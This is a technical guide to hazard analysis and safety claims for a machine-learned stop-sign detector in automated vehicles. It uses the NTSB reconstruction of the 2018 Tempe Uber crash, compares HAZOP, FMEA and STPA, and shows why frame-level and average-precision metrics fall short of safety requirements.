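| Miss | The vehicle approaches the junction without slowing | Fog or low sun that the training images barely covered; a rare case, such as a sign behind a branch; missing boxes in the labels; a sticker or cover on the sign |
| False detection | The vehicle brakes on a clear road | Reliance on an incidental cue, such as a red board near a junction; wrong labels; a fake sign |
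| Wrong class | The vehicle treats a stop sign as a give-way sign and slows without halting | Labels that confuse the two classes; faded signs; poisoned labels; stickers |
| Wrong position | The vehicle stops for a sign on another road, or halts past the line | Badly placed boxes in the labels; steep or curved roads that are rare in the training data; compression for the vehicle's chip |
| Flicker between frames | The detection or its class comes and goes | A distant, dirty or dark sign that scores close to the decision threshold; compression |
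| Late output | The detection is correct but leaves too little road for braking | An overloaded computer; a model too large for the chip; a detector that recognises only large, nearby signs; an attacker who floods the computer with work |
| Confident output on unfamiliar input | The vehicle acts without hesitation on an object that was not in the training data | A new type of sign or vehicle; a manipulated image |

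Tests on single images do not show flicker. Suppose the object database accepts a sign only after three detections in a row. A detector that repeatedly finds the sign in two frames and misses it in the next is right in two thirds of frames, but the database never accepts the sign.

Confident output on unfamiliar input is harder to notice, because the output looks normal. Many classifiers compute a score z for each class they know and convert the scores to confidences with the softmax function:

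pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The confidences always add up to 1, whatever the image contains. With three classes and scores of 6, 2 and 1, the top class gets a confidence of 97.6%, even if the image shows something that belongs to none of the three. A separate check for novelty can help, but it can also miss new objects. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may not detect the features that make an object new.

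The causes in the right-hand column leave different traces, which can help the team tell them apart. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in service and those in the training data, produces errors that cluster in particular conditions. The vehicle may enter conditions that the training images barely covered, or the images may have come from a simulator. The shift can also be only in how often each situation occurs. Suppose a detector misses 40% of half-hidden signs and 0.5% of all others. Weighting each miss rate by its group's share of signs gives an overall miss rate of 0.9% in a city where 1% of signs are half hidden, and 4.5% in a region of tall hedges where 10% are.

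An incidental cue is something that accompanies the object in the training images without being part of it. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on background snow as evidence of a bear. A stop-sign detector might similarly learn to rely on the white line across the road. It would miss signs where the line had worn away. The team could check for this by photographing the same sign with the line covered.

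Label errors are easy to overlook if the test data contains them too. If a contractor told its staff to skip signs seen at an angle, both the training and test labels would omit those signs, and a detector that ignored them would score well. Compression is simpler to check. The team runs the same images through the laboratory model and the version on the vehicle's chip, then compares the outputs, particularly for distant signs whose scores are already close to the threshold. Manipulation can produce any of the seven failure modes. A later section covers how to assess attacks, but the hazard entry has to name them.

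### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the system's recorded data to reconstruct what its software did.

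Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, while the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a laser sensor, detected an unknown object, which the software classified as "other". Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the classification alternated several times between vehicle and other. It changed to bicycle at 2.6 seconds, other at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2.

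These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's movement by combining its previous positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. When the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the pedestrian as a new, stationary object, and whenever the class stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software placed her fully in the vehicle's path only at 1.2 seconds.

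The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that situation the design called for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, and did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The vehicle hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

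Late recognition probably mattered more than the one-second delay. Uber's system limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. A rough calculation with those limits suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres.

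The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that accidents can happen even when no individual component has failed. A team that looked only for failed components would have missed much of what went wrong in Tempe.

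### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Engineers have several established methods for finding failure modes before an accident, and three of them suit different parts of the work on a learned component.

#### Guideword review (HAZOP)

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, began in the chemical industry. A team from several disciplines takes each function of a system and asks how it could deviate from its intended behaviour. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" keep the search systematic. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

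When the team applies the guide words to the detector's output, "no" gives a miss, "more" gives a false detection, "other than" gives a wrong class or position, and "late" gives late output. The team needs an extra word, such as "intermittent", to find flicker. Confident output on unfamiliar input looks normal, so no guide word applied to the output will find it. To find it, the team has to apply "other than" to the camera image as well.

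HAZOP works well for a learned component because the team needs only a statement of what the output should be and doesn't have to examine the weights. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems with learned components and describes it as easier to carry out and communicate than STPA. However, HAZOP looks for deviations from intended behaviour, so it can miss a hazard when the intended behaviour is itself unsafe. Uber intended its software to discard tracking history and to delay braking, so a team that used the design as its reference would have found no deviation. A team that had written "brake in time to avoid people" as the intention would have had a better chance of finding the hazard.

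#### Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)

FMEA works upwards from the parts. The team divides the system into components, states the function of each, and lists how each could fail, why, and with what effect. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next. If a lens heater breaks, for example, the lens fogs, the detector misses the sign and the vehicle fails to stop. The team then scores each failure mode and calculates a risk priority number:

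RPN = severity × probability of occurrence × difficulty of detection

With five-point scales, the number runs from 1 to 125, and teams deal with the highest numbers first.

The method is good at finding faults in the equipment and code around the model, such as a blocked lens or a wrong image size. It is less useful for the model itself, because nobody can divide the weights into parts that each have a function. The team has to treat the network as one component and may have no basis for scoring how often it fails in untested conditions.

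FMEA also considers one cause at a time. In Tempe, a single change of class would have done little harm if the software had kept the tracking history. Teams can find such combinations of causes by adding a fault tree, which starts from the hazard and joins its causes with AND and OR gates.

#### System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)

In STPA, the team treats safety as a control problem and works down from the losses it wants to prevent. The team draws a diagram of who or what commands each action and what feedback that controller receives. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is wrong, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon. It then looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

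A review of the detector alone might miss the problem of a vehicle brake command that "stops too soon." When the vehicle halts at the line, the sign may be outside the camera's view. The detector then correctly reports no sign, and the decision software might release the brake.

STPA would have been the most direct way to identify Uber's braking delay, because the system was designed to suppress braking for one second, which makes the brake command late. STPA also treats the operator as a controller, which leads the team to ask what happens if the operator does nothing. However, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not focus on failures or on the likelihood of a risk, so the team needs another source for its tolerable rate.

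Ordinary STPA also tends to stop at "the detector gave wrong feedback" without explaining why. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that also models the learned component's development process and inner functions. Labelling an image could then be treated as a control action, and a missing or wrong label as an unsafe control action. In the paper's own comparison, ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because DeepSTPA models more actions, but the extra detail takes more time.

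### Comparisons of the methods

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then used FMEA on the same system description. The researchers roughly estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

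FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, for a total of 30 distinct hazards after the researchers matched the two lists. Their matching table pairs 13 of the FMEA hazards with 11 of the STPA hazards, because some of the STPA entries were broader. That leaves 8 hazards found only by FMEA and 11 found only by STPA. (The paper's diagram gives 9 for STPA, which seems to come from subtracting 13 from both lists.) The types of hazard were similar, and neither method found any human errors. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication between components.

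Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. Another reading is that a team using only STPA would have missed 27% of the hazards, and a team using only FMEA would have missed 37%. But only one analyst used each method, so we can't tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts.

The study also has limited relevance to learned components. For missing or incorrect object detection, its STPA listed causes such as failed or malfunctioning sensors and lost, corrupted or delayed messages. It did not list a working detector that fails to recognise an object, which is the main concern with a learned component.

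*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model at three scopes. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, which gives some idea of the time needed for a learned system. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) considered the four methods for automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them.

The evidence is too thin to rank the methods, but they have different strengths, so a team could divide the work among them. For the stop-sign detector, the team could use HAZOP on each output to list the failure modes, STPA on each driving command to find how those outputs cause harm, and FMEA on the hardware and conventional software. Failure modes found by any method belong in the same hazard log.

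### A hazard entry for a missed stop sign

The entry below is for the vehicle's most obvious hazard. All its values are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Vehicle enters a junction without stopping at a stop sign |
| Operating conditions | Public roads at up to 50 km/h; day and night; dry or wet surface; rain below 0.77 cm per hour; visibility of at least 244 metres; no snow |
| Failure mode | Miss: the object database contains no confirmed stop sign when the vehicle is 40 metres from the line |
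| Accidental causes | Fog, low sun or faded paint that the training images barely covered; signs partly hidden by plants; missing or wrong labels; reliance on the painted line; compression for the vehicle's chip |
| Malicious causes | Altered labels at the contractor; replaced weights; a sticker on the sign; a covered or stolen sign |
| Severity | Collision with crossing traffic at up to 50 km/h; could be fatal |
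| Tolerable rate | One missed sign per 50,000 miles from accidental causes |
| Controls | Tracking across frames; stored map of permanent signs; emergency brake for crossing traffic, which may act too late; label audit; signed software updates |
| Linked claim | Claim 12: within these conditions, the detector reports stop signs on the vehicle's path at least 40 metres before the line |
| Evidence | Test report for the deployed model, by weather and light; label audit; comparison of laboratory and vehicle outputs; attack tests (not yet done) |
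| Owner | The perception safety engineer, by name; the security engineer, by name, for malicious causes |
| Reopen if | The team retrains or compresses the model, changes the camera or chip, or extends the operating conditions; a control is removed or weakened; a vehicle misses a sign in service; researchers publish an attack on a similar detector |

The failure mode describes a whole approach to the junction, because one missed frame may be harmless. The 40 metres are based on the vehicle's stopping distance. The vehicle needs 27.6 metres to brake to a stop from 50 km/h on a wet road, assuming a cautious deceleration of 3.5 m/s². Half a second for processing and brake response adds 6.9 metres, and the rest is margin. Flicker and late output can lead to the same hazard, so they have their own entries, linked to this one.

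Operating conditions need numbers that a test team can check. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) show how to derive such conditions for an automated parking system. They trace the events before and after each hazard, then list the conditions that affect each event. For example, fog and sun angle affect detection, while a wet surface affects braking. The rain and visibility limits in the entry above are category boundaries from their table.

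Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine their limits automatically from simulated drives, but engineers have to check the results. If the fog values are visibility in metres, as in their table, one of the learned rules accepts fast driving in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2,600 metres and rejects it when visibility is better. No engineer would write that rule, and it probably reflects gaps in the simulated data.

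Accidental and malicious causes are in the same entry because they lead to the same collision and may share controls. A label audit can find both honest mistakes and deliberate changes. If the security team keeps malicious causes in a separate log, a safety engineer might remove the audit without knowing that the security case relies on it.

However, the tolerable rate applies only to accidental causes, because an attacker can wait for years and then strike every vehicle in a week. Scoring attacks like random faults can understate their risk. In their FMEA, Sulaman and colleagues gave an attacker posing as a measurement device the maximum severity of 5, but a probability score of 1 and a detection score of 3 resulted in a risk priority number of only 15. The highest number in the analysis was 80. They describe the number as misleading in such cases. The next section converts the rate for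 accidental causes into a requirement on the detector.

Unlike the full entry, one that reads "AI may be inaccurate" is true of every learned component, so no test could contradict it and no improvement could close it. A detector that misses one sign in a million and one that misses half of them would have the same entry. The braking engineers also couldn't tell from it whether to prepare for missed signs or false ones, which need different controls.

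A more plausible bad entry is "Detector performs poorly in bad weather; driver supervises; closed". It has a cause and a control, but it sets no limits for "poorly" or "bad", and nobody has shown that the driver can react in time. "Closed" is the most dangerous part because the next engineer will take it to mean that no work remains.

### Entries for the Tempe crash

Uber's test vehicle would have needed several entries under a hazard such as "Vehicle fails to brake for a person crossing the road". The right-hand column lists changes Uber made after the crash, according to the NTSB.

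| What happened | Entry that would have named it | Uber's later change |
|---|---|---|
| The class alternated between vehicle, bicycle and other | Flicker: the class of a person in the road changes between frames, so the predicted path is wrong | Updated the detection software |
| The software discarded the tracking history | After a class change, the software treats a moving person as a new, stationary object | Software keeps previous positions when the class changes |
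| The software had no goal for a person crossing away from a crosswalk | The software fails to predict that a pedestrian will cross mid-block | Software can assign that goal |
| Braking waited for one second, and the design ruled out hard braking merely to reduce an impact | Late output: the brake command arrives too late, or stays too weak, after the software recognises a hazard | Ended the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact |

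According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version would have classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, and the software contained other changes. The result suggests that these failures were fixable but does not show how the new version would have handled a different pedestrian.

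The braking delay also shows why hazard entries need links to each other. It was a control for false detections, but it made the consequences of late recognition worse. If the entry for false detections had listed the delay under "controls" and linked to the entry for late braking, the conflict would have been visible. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

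Uber should also have reopened the hazard entries when it disabled a control. The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

A team writing these entries in 2017, before the crash, might not have thought of the tracking history, but Uber already knew about mid-block crossings. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there or on similar roads, and operator training covered jaywalking. Kroll and colleagues find the same pattern in earlier disasters, where organisations did not act on hazards that people already knew about.

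Uber's main control for such cases was the operator. A hazard entry would have required evidence that operators watched the road. Uber could have got this from the camera pointed at them, but the NTSB found that the company rarely reviewed the recordings. On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards the centre console.

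## Turning a hazard into claims that can be tested

The hazard entry for a missed stop sign sets a tolerable rate of one miss from accidental causes per 50,000 miles. The team can't check a detector against this rate directly, because detector tests count errors per image, not per mile. They have to convert the rate into a claim about signs and then into measurements on camera frames. At each step, someone has to show that a detector that meets the new claim would also meet the previous one. Otherwise, a detector could pass every test and still miss signs much more often than the tolerable rate.

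### From a rate per mile to a rate per sign

The conversion depends on how often the vehicle meets a stop sign. If r is the tolerable number of misses per mile and n is the number of signs per mile, the allowed probability of missing any one sign is:

p = r / n

Suppose the vehicle meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, or 10,000 signs in 50,000 miles. If one miss per 50,000 miles is tolerable, it may miss one sign in 10,000. The figure of 200 is an assumption, so the case should state it beside the claim. In a city with a stop sign every mile, the same tolerable rate would allow only one miss in 50,000 signs.

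This allowance covers everything between the camera and the object database, so the detector may not get all of it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes a way to divide it. Analysts link each cause from the HAZOP to its consequence through a chain of intermediate events and join the chains in a fault tree. They then try different ways of dividing the top event's probability among the components until they find a practical one.

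If any one of several failures is enough to miss a sign, their small probabilities roughly add up. Out of ten misses per 100,000 signs, the team might allow seven for the detector, two for the tracking software and one for a blocked camera or overloaded computer. If a sign is missed only when two things both fail, their probabilities can be multiplied, provided the failures are independent. The stored map could serve as a backup for the detector, but their failures may not be independent, because a temporary sign that is missing from the map may also be dirty, tilted or badly placed, which makes it harder to detect. To keep the example simple, the detector gets the whole allowance of one miss in 10,000 signs, and the map is not counted as a backup.

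The tolerable rate also needs a justification. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. The *Reliability Assessment* paper lists several principles from existing regulation, including the UK rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. It describes average human performance as a promising benchmark for many systems with learned components. However, the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle could match it and still be worse than a careful driver.

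### The published requirements

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the stop-sign example for BSI. His requirements are nearly identical to those of Paterson and colleagues, with whom he developed AMLAS:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres |
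| False detection | Report a stop sign where there is none with a probability below 1% in each frame |
| Position | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model performance | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| Model robustness | Reach the same score over a stated range of conditions |

The top three rows are the safety requirements from the scoping stage of AMLAS, and the last two are the measurable requirements from its second stage. The range of conditions is:

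| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Both publications explain that the detection requirement comes from a permissible number of misses per 1,000 miles, but neither gives that number. A reader therefore can't check whether 95% of frames is strict enough.

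Ambiguous wording can also make a requirement impossible to check. In Hawkins's version of the false detection requirement, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it must correctly report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames, but the sentence could also mean that false detections are acceptable in up to 99% of frames. The table uses Paterson and colleagues' wording, which has only one reading.

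### From frames to signs

The detection requirement counts frames, but the hazard depends on signs. Suppose the vehicle loses a sign only if ten frames in a row all fail, and the detector fails in 5% of frames. The probability of losing the sign depends on how the failures are related:

Independent failures: 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10¹³

Fully correlated failures: 0.05 = 1 in 20

A detector that exactly meets the 95% requirement is about a billion times better than the one-in-10,000 requirement if its failures are independent, but 500 times worse if they are fully correlated, so that a sign missed once is missed every time.

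Real detectors fall between these extremes, but even a little correlation can use up the allowance. Suppose the detector never finds 1% of signs, perhaps because plants hide them, and misses the others in 4% of frames at random. Its frame miss rate is again about 5%. The random misses almost never affect all ten frames, but the vehicle misses every hidden sign, which is one sign in 100. Improving the detector on the other signs would lower its frame miss rate but make almost no difference to safety.

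Errors in successive images of the same traffic sign can be strongly correlated. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, used 1,307 series of images from Germany, each recorded as a car approached one sign. They added synthetic rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects, and trained a network to classify the signs. On test series of ten images, the network misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over each series was still wrong in 3.69% of cases, or about one in 27. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in every image, fewer than one vote in 1,800 would have been wrong.

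Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during an approach. Their study design contributed to it, because most of the synthetic defects stayed the same throughout each series, but real fog and dirt do not usually vanish between frames either. The network classified signs already cropped from the image, so the exact figures do not carry over to a detector. They are still good evidence against multiplying frame error rates together.

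Another weakness of counting frames is that slow vehicles produce more of them. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the camera takes about 29 frames while the vehicle travels from 80 to 40 metres from the line. A minute in a queue closer to the sign adds 600 easy frames. A detector that failed in all 29 distant frames and succeeded in all 600 near ones would score 95.4% and pass the detection requirement, but it would detect the sign too late for a vehicle arriving on an empty road.

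The main claim should therefore be stated per approach. With the hazard entry's definition of a miss, it becomes "On at most one approach in 10,000, the object database contains no confirmed stop sign when the vehicle is 40 metres from the line." Testing this claim takes much more data, because each approach counts once, however many frames it contains. Developers can still use the per-frame error rate as a quick measure of progress, but it cannot support the claim without evidence about how the errors cluster.

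### False detections per hour

At ten frames a second, the camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-detection limit of 1% per frame allows 360 false detections an hour.

How often the vehicle brakes for false detections again depends on whether they cluster. Suppose the object database confirms a sign only after three detections in a row. If the errors are independent, three occur in a row about 0.036 times an hour, or once in 28 hours. If the errors instead come from advertising boards, and each board is misread for the three seconds it is in view, each causes 30 frames of false detections. The limit then allows 12 boards an hour, and the vehicle may brake for each one.

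The claim about false detections should limit unnecessary braking per mile or per hour, at the rate set in the hazard entry for false detections. The team also has to test this claim and the claim about misses with the same confirmation rule, because requiring five detections in a row would reduce false braking but delay or miss some real signs.

### What average precision leaves out

Mean average precision combines several kinds of error into one score. To calculate it, a tester decides which predicted boxes are correct by comparing each one with the box that a person drew:

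IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area the boxes cover

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch, and a prediction counts as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The tester can then calculate:

Precision = correct detections / all detections

Recall = correct detections / all real signs

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the developer sets a cut-off below which the system ignores boxes. A lower cut-off finds more signs but usually lets in more false detections. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) defines average precision as the area under this curve, and mean average precision as the mean over all classes of object. Some versions also average over IoU thresholds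 from 0.5 to 0.95. When stop signs are the only class, mean average precision is the same as average precision, but its value depends heavily on the IoU threshold, which Hawkins does not specify.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets the 95% detection requirement. Consider a detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test frames, never finds the other 10% at any cut-off, and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so the area under the curve is:

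1 × 0.9 = 0.90

This detector fails the detection requirement because it misses signs in 10% of frames instead of 5%. It still passes the performance requirement because its perfect precision offsets those misses in the score. The absence of false alarms does not protect a driver in the crossing traffic from a missed sign.

The score also depends on how many test frames contain no sign. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and reports a false one in 1% of empty frames. If the test set has equal numbers of frames with and without signs, its precision is 99%. If only one frame in 100 shows a sign, as might happen on the road, the same detector's precision falls to 49%. A team could therefore move the score above or below 0.90 by changing the mix of images, without changing the model.

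An IoU threshold can also miss position errors, because IoU measures overlap in the image and the safety requirement is in metres. Suppose a sign 80 metres away appears 9.4 pixels wide and the vehicle estimates its distance from its apparent width. If the predicted box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still about 0.82, well above a threshold of 0.5. But the vehicle places the sign at about 72 metres, an error of nearly 8 metres against a limit of 1.2. A vehicle that measured distance with lidar would avoid this problem, so how much an IoU threshold shows about position error depends on the rest of the system.

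Hawkins asks developers to justify that the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. For position, he and Paterson and colleagues describe the check as showing that an IoU below the threshold also violates the distance requirement. That would show that the threshold is no stricter than necessary, but a safety argument needs the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres puts the IoU below the threshold.

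Other researchers have also questioned mean average precision, the standard score. *USC* (2022), a paper on 3D object detectors, reports that a safety metric identified many unsafe situations when compared with mean average precision. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a safety-weighted recall, which measures how much of the danger in a scene the detector finds. A detector with few false alarms but poor safety-weighted recall might be acceptable on a quiet motorway but not in a city.

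Such measures are closer to the hazard, but a new composite can have the same defect as the old one. For example, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats precision and accuracy as equally important, though there is no obvious reason to do so for a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, although their example uses one. The simplest remedy is to keep separate limits for misses, unnecessary braking and position, and use average precision only to compare candidate models.

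### Claims about performance, robustness and attack

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that acceptability criteria in safety cases for AI were often underspecified. Many claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without giving a threshold or establishing how safe the baseline was.

For the stop-sign detector, the team needs claims about performance in ordinary use, robustness in difficult conditions, and resistance to attack. The values here are illustrative.

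| Subject | Claim | Assumptions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Across the operating domain, the vehicle misses a stop sign on at most one approach in 10,000 | The vehicle meets 200 signs per 1,000 miles; the test approaches have the same mix of roads, weather and light as those in service; the team tested the version it deploys |
| Robustness | In each listed combination of conditions within the domain, the vehicle misses a sign on at most one approach in 1,000 | The list includes every condition that matters; synthetic fog affects the detector as real fog does; the vehicle can tell when it has left the domain |
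| Attack | An attacker who may cover up to 10% of a sign with stickers, and may try 10,000 designs on a vehicle of the same model, finds none that makes the vehicle miss the sign | The attacker cannot read or change the weights; larger coverings and stolen signs have their own claims |

The *Reliability Assessment* paper gives definitions for classifiers that make the differences precise. Let x be an input, which here is a whole approach to a sign. Op(x) is the operational profile, meaning the probability that x is the next input in service. The failure probability behind the performance claim is:

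λ = ∫ 1[output for x is wrong] Op(x) dx

The term in square brackets is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, so λ is the average failure rate in service. The definition treats successive inputs as independent, which would be a poor assumption for video frames but is more plausible for separate approaches.

For robustness, the same average covers only a small region η of similar inputs, such as approaches in heavy rain, and counts correct outputs:

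R(η) = ∫ 1[output for x is correct] Op(x | x in η) dx

Some definitions of robustness require only that the output stays the same throughout the region. The paper points out that a classifier which always answers "dog" would be perfectly robust under these definitions, so a safety claim has to refer to the correct output.

The attack claim concerns the worst input an attacker can find instead of the average, as in the earlier comparison of safety and security aims. The paper argues for averages because guarantees for every input are rarely achievable and practical applications can accept some risk. Averages are reasonable for fog but not for an attacker, so the attack claim states limits on the attacker's means instead of a failure rate.

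Lee and colleagues distinguish limits imposed by controls around a model from those that come from the model's own behaviour. In the attack claim, the assumption that nobody can change the weights depends on signed updates and access control, which engineers can inspect with conventional methods. Resistance to stickers has to come from the detector or from a second source of information. The team should write these as separate claims because they need different evidence.

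A robustness claim needs its limits stated in physical units. The table of conditions gives 1,728 combinations (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3), but two testers could disagree about what counts as "medium" fog. The hazard entry avoids this by giving its limits for visibility in metres and for rain in centimetres per hour. Combinations outside those limits need no performance claim, provided the vehicle can recognise them and respond safely.

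The claim also has to apply to each combination separately. If a tenth of the test frames are foggy, a detector that finds signs in 98% of the clear frames and only 68% of the foggy ones still scores 95% overall. The separate limits also have to be checked against the overall limit. If a tenth of all approaches were foggy, one miss in 1,000 foggy approaches would use up the whole allowance of one miss in 10,000 approaches.

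Hawkins tested his selected model by adding increasing amounts of synthetic haze to the images. The model kept a mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. That level is a setting in an image-processing model, so the team has to convert it to visibility in metres before comparing the result with the operating domain. The mathematical proof that can accompany this kind of test covers only the images in the verification data, at haze levels below the stated one, and does not directly apply to a new image of another sign.

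Human performance can help set the limits. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that a change to an image should not affect the system's decision if it does not affect a person's. The paper derives numerical requirements for eight kinds of image change from experiments with about 2,000 people, which gives a reason to choose one haze level over another. However, looking at a picture is a different task from driving. A camera also has defects, such as sensor noise, that a driver's eyes do not, and the team would need to add those conditions itself.

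### The argument in words

The AMLAS templates show how these claims fit together. For the stop-sign detector, the part of the argument that concerns requirements would run as follows:

- Top claim: the detector satisfies the safety requirement allocated to it, which is at most one missed sign in 10,000 approaches. The context is the operating domain and the design of the vehicle. The assumption is that the vehicle's hazard analysis produced the right requirement.
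  - Claim about validity: any model that meets the measurable requirements will also meet the allocated one. The evidence is expert review and simulation.
  - Claim about the model: this model meets the measurable requirements.
    - It meets the performance requirement.
    - It meets the robustness requirement in each combination of conditions.

Verification must then support each of the two lowest claims. Besides a passing result, Paterson and colleagues ask the team to argue that the test data can reveal a failure, that the test computer represents the one in the vehicle, and that the testers worked independently of the developers. If the team uses a mathematical proof, it has to show that the property it proved captures the intent of the requirement.

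The problem with using average precision is in the claim about validity. A test report with a score of 0.93 would be good evidence that the model meets a requirement of 0.90. A reviewer who looked only at that branch would find nothing wrong, but the detector might still miss one sign in 20 on every approach. Adding more test images would make the score more accurate but would not support the claim about validity.

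A team can check validity by simulating a system that meets the measurable requirements and observing what happens, as Paterson and colleagues describe. The simulation should use the worst detector that the requirements permit. For the published detection requirement, this could be an artificial detector that misses a random 5% of signs in every frame. The simulated vehicle would fail to stop at those signs, and the team would discover the problem before training a model.

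It also helps to name the kind of reasoning in each step, because each kind can go wrong differently. The *Reliability Assessment* paper lists five building blocks for arguments, which come from a study of real safety cases:

| Building block | Use in the stop-sign case | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Converts misses per mile into misses per sign | The number of signs per mile |
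| Concretion, which makes a claim more precise | Turns "early enough" into "40 metres before the line" | Speed, braking and processing time |
| Decomposition | Splits the claim by weather and light | Whether the parts cover the whole domain |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about misses with one about average precision | Whether the two are equivalent |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches the test report | Whether the report supports the claim as worded |

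The attack claim needs its own branch in the security case, linked to the same hazard entry. Zeroual and colleagues published security argument patterns for deep neural networks in 2023, and these could be a starting point.

### Large pre-trained driving models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model rather than a separate stop-sign detector. The model takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and a written commentary. Developers usually build such a model on a large network already trained on a broad collection of images and text.

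With such a model, the team may have no bounding boxes to score. The main claim must therefore be about the vehicle's behaviour, for example that it stops before the line on all but one approach in 10,000. The calculation for converting miles to signs stays the same. But a failure is harder to trace, because the model may have missed the sign or seen it and chosen the wrong action. The model's commentary might help distinguish these cases, but the team would need evidence that its comments about a sign match what determines its driving.

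A system that takes instructions also has hazards that a detector does not. A passenger might tell the vehicle to reverse when someone is behind it, or to keep going at a stop sign. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose two argument patterns, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by driving situation, such as intersections, overtaking or reversing, because the same instruction can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. To find the safe cases, Yu and colleagues extended the usual automotive hazard analysis to also record what should happen when the system follows a harmless instruction.

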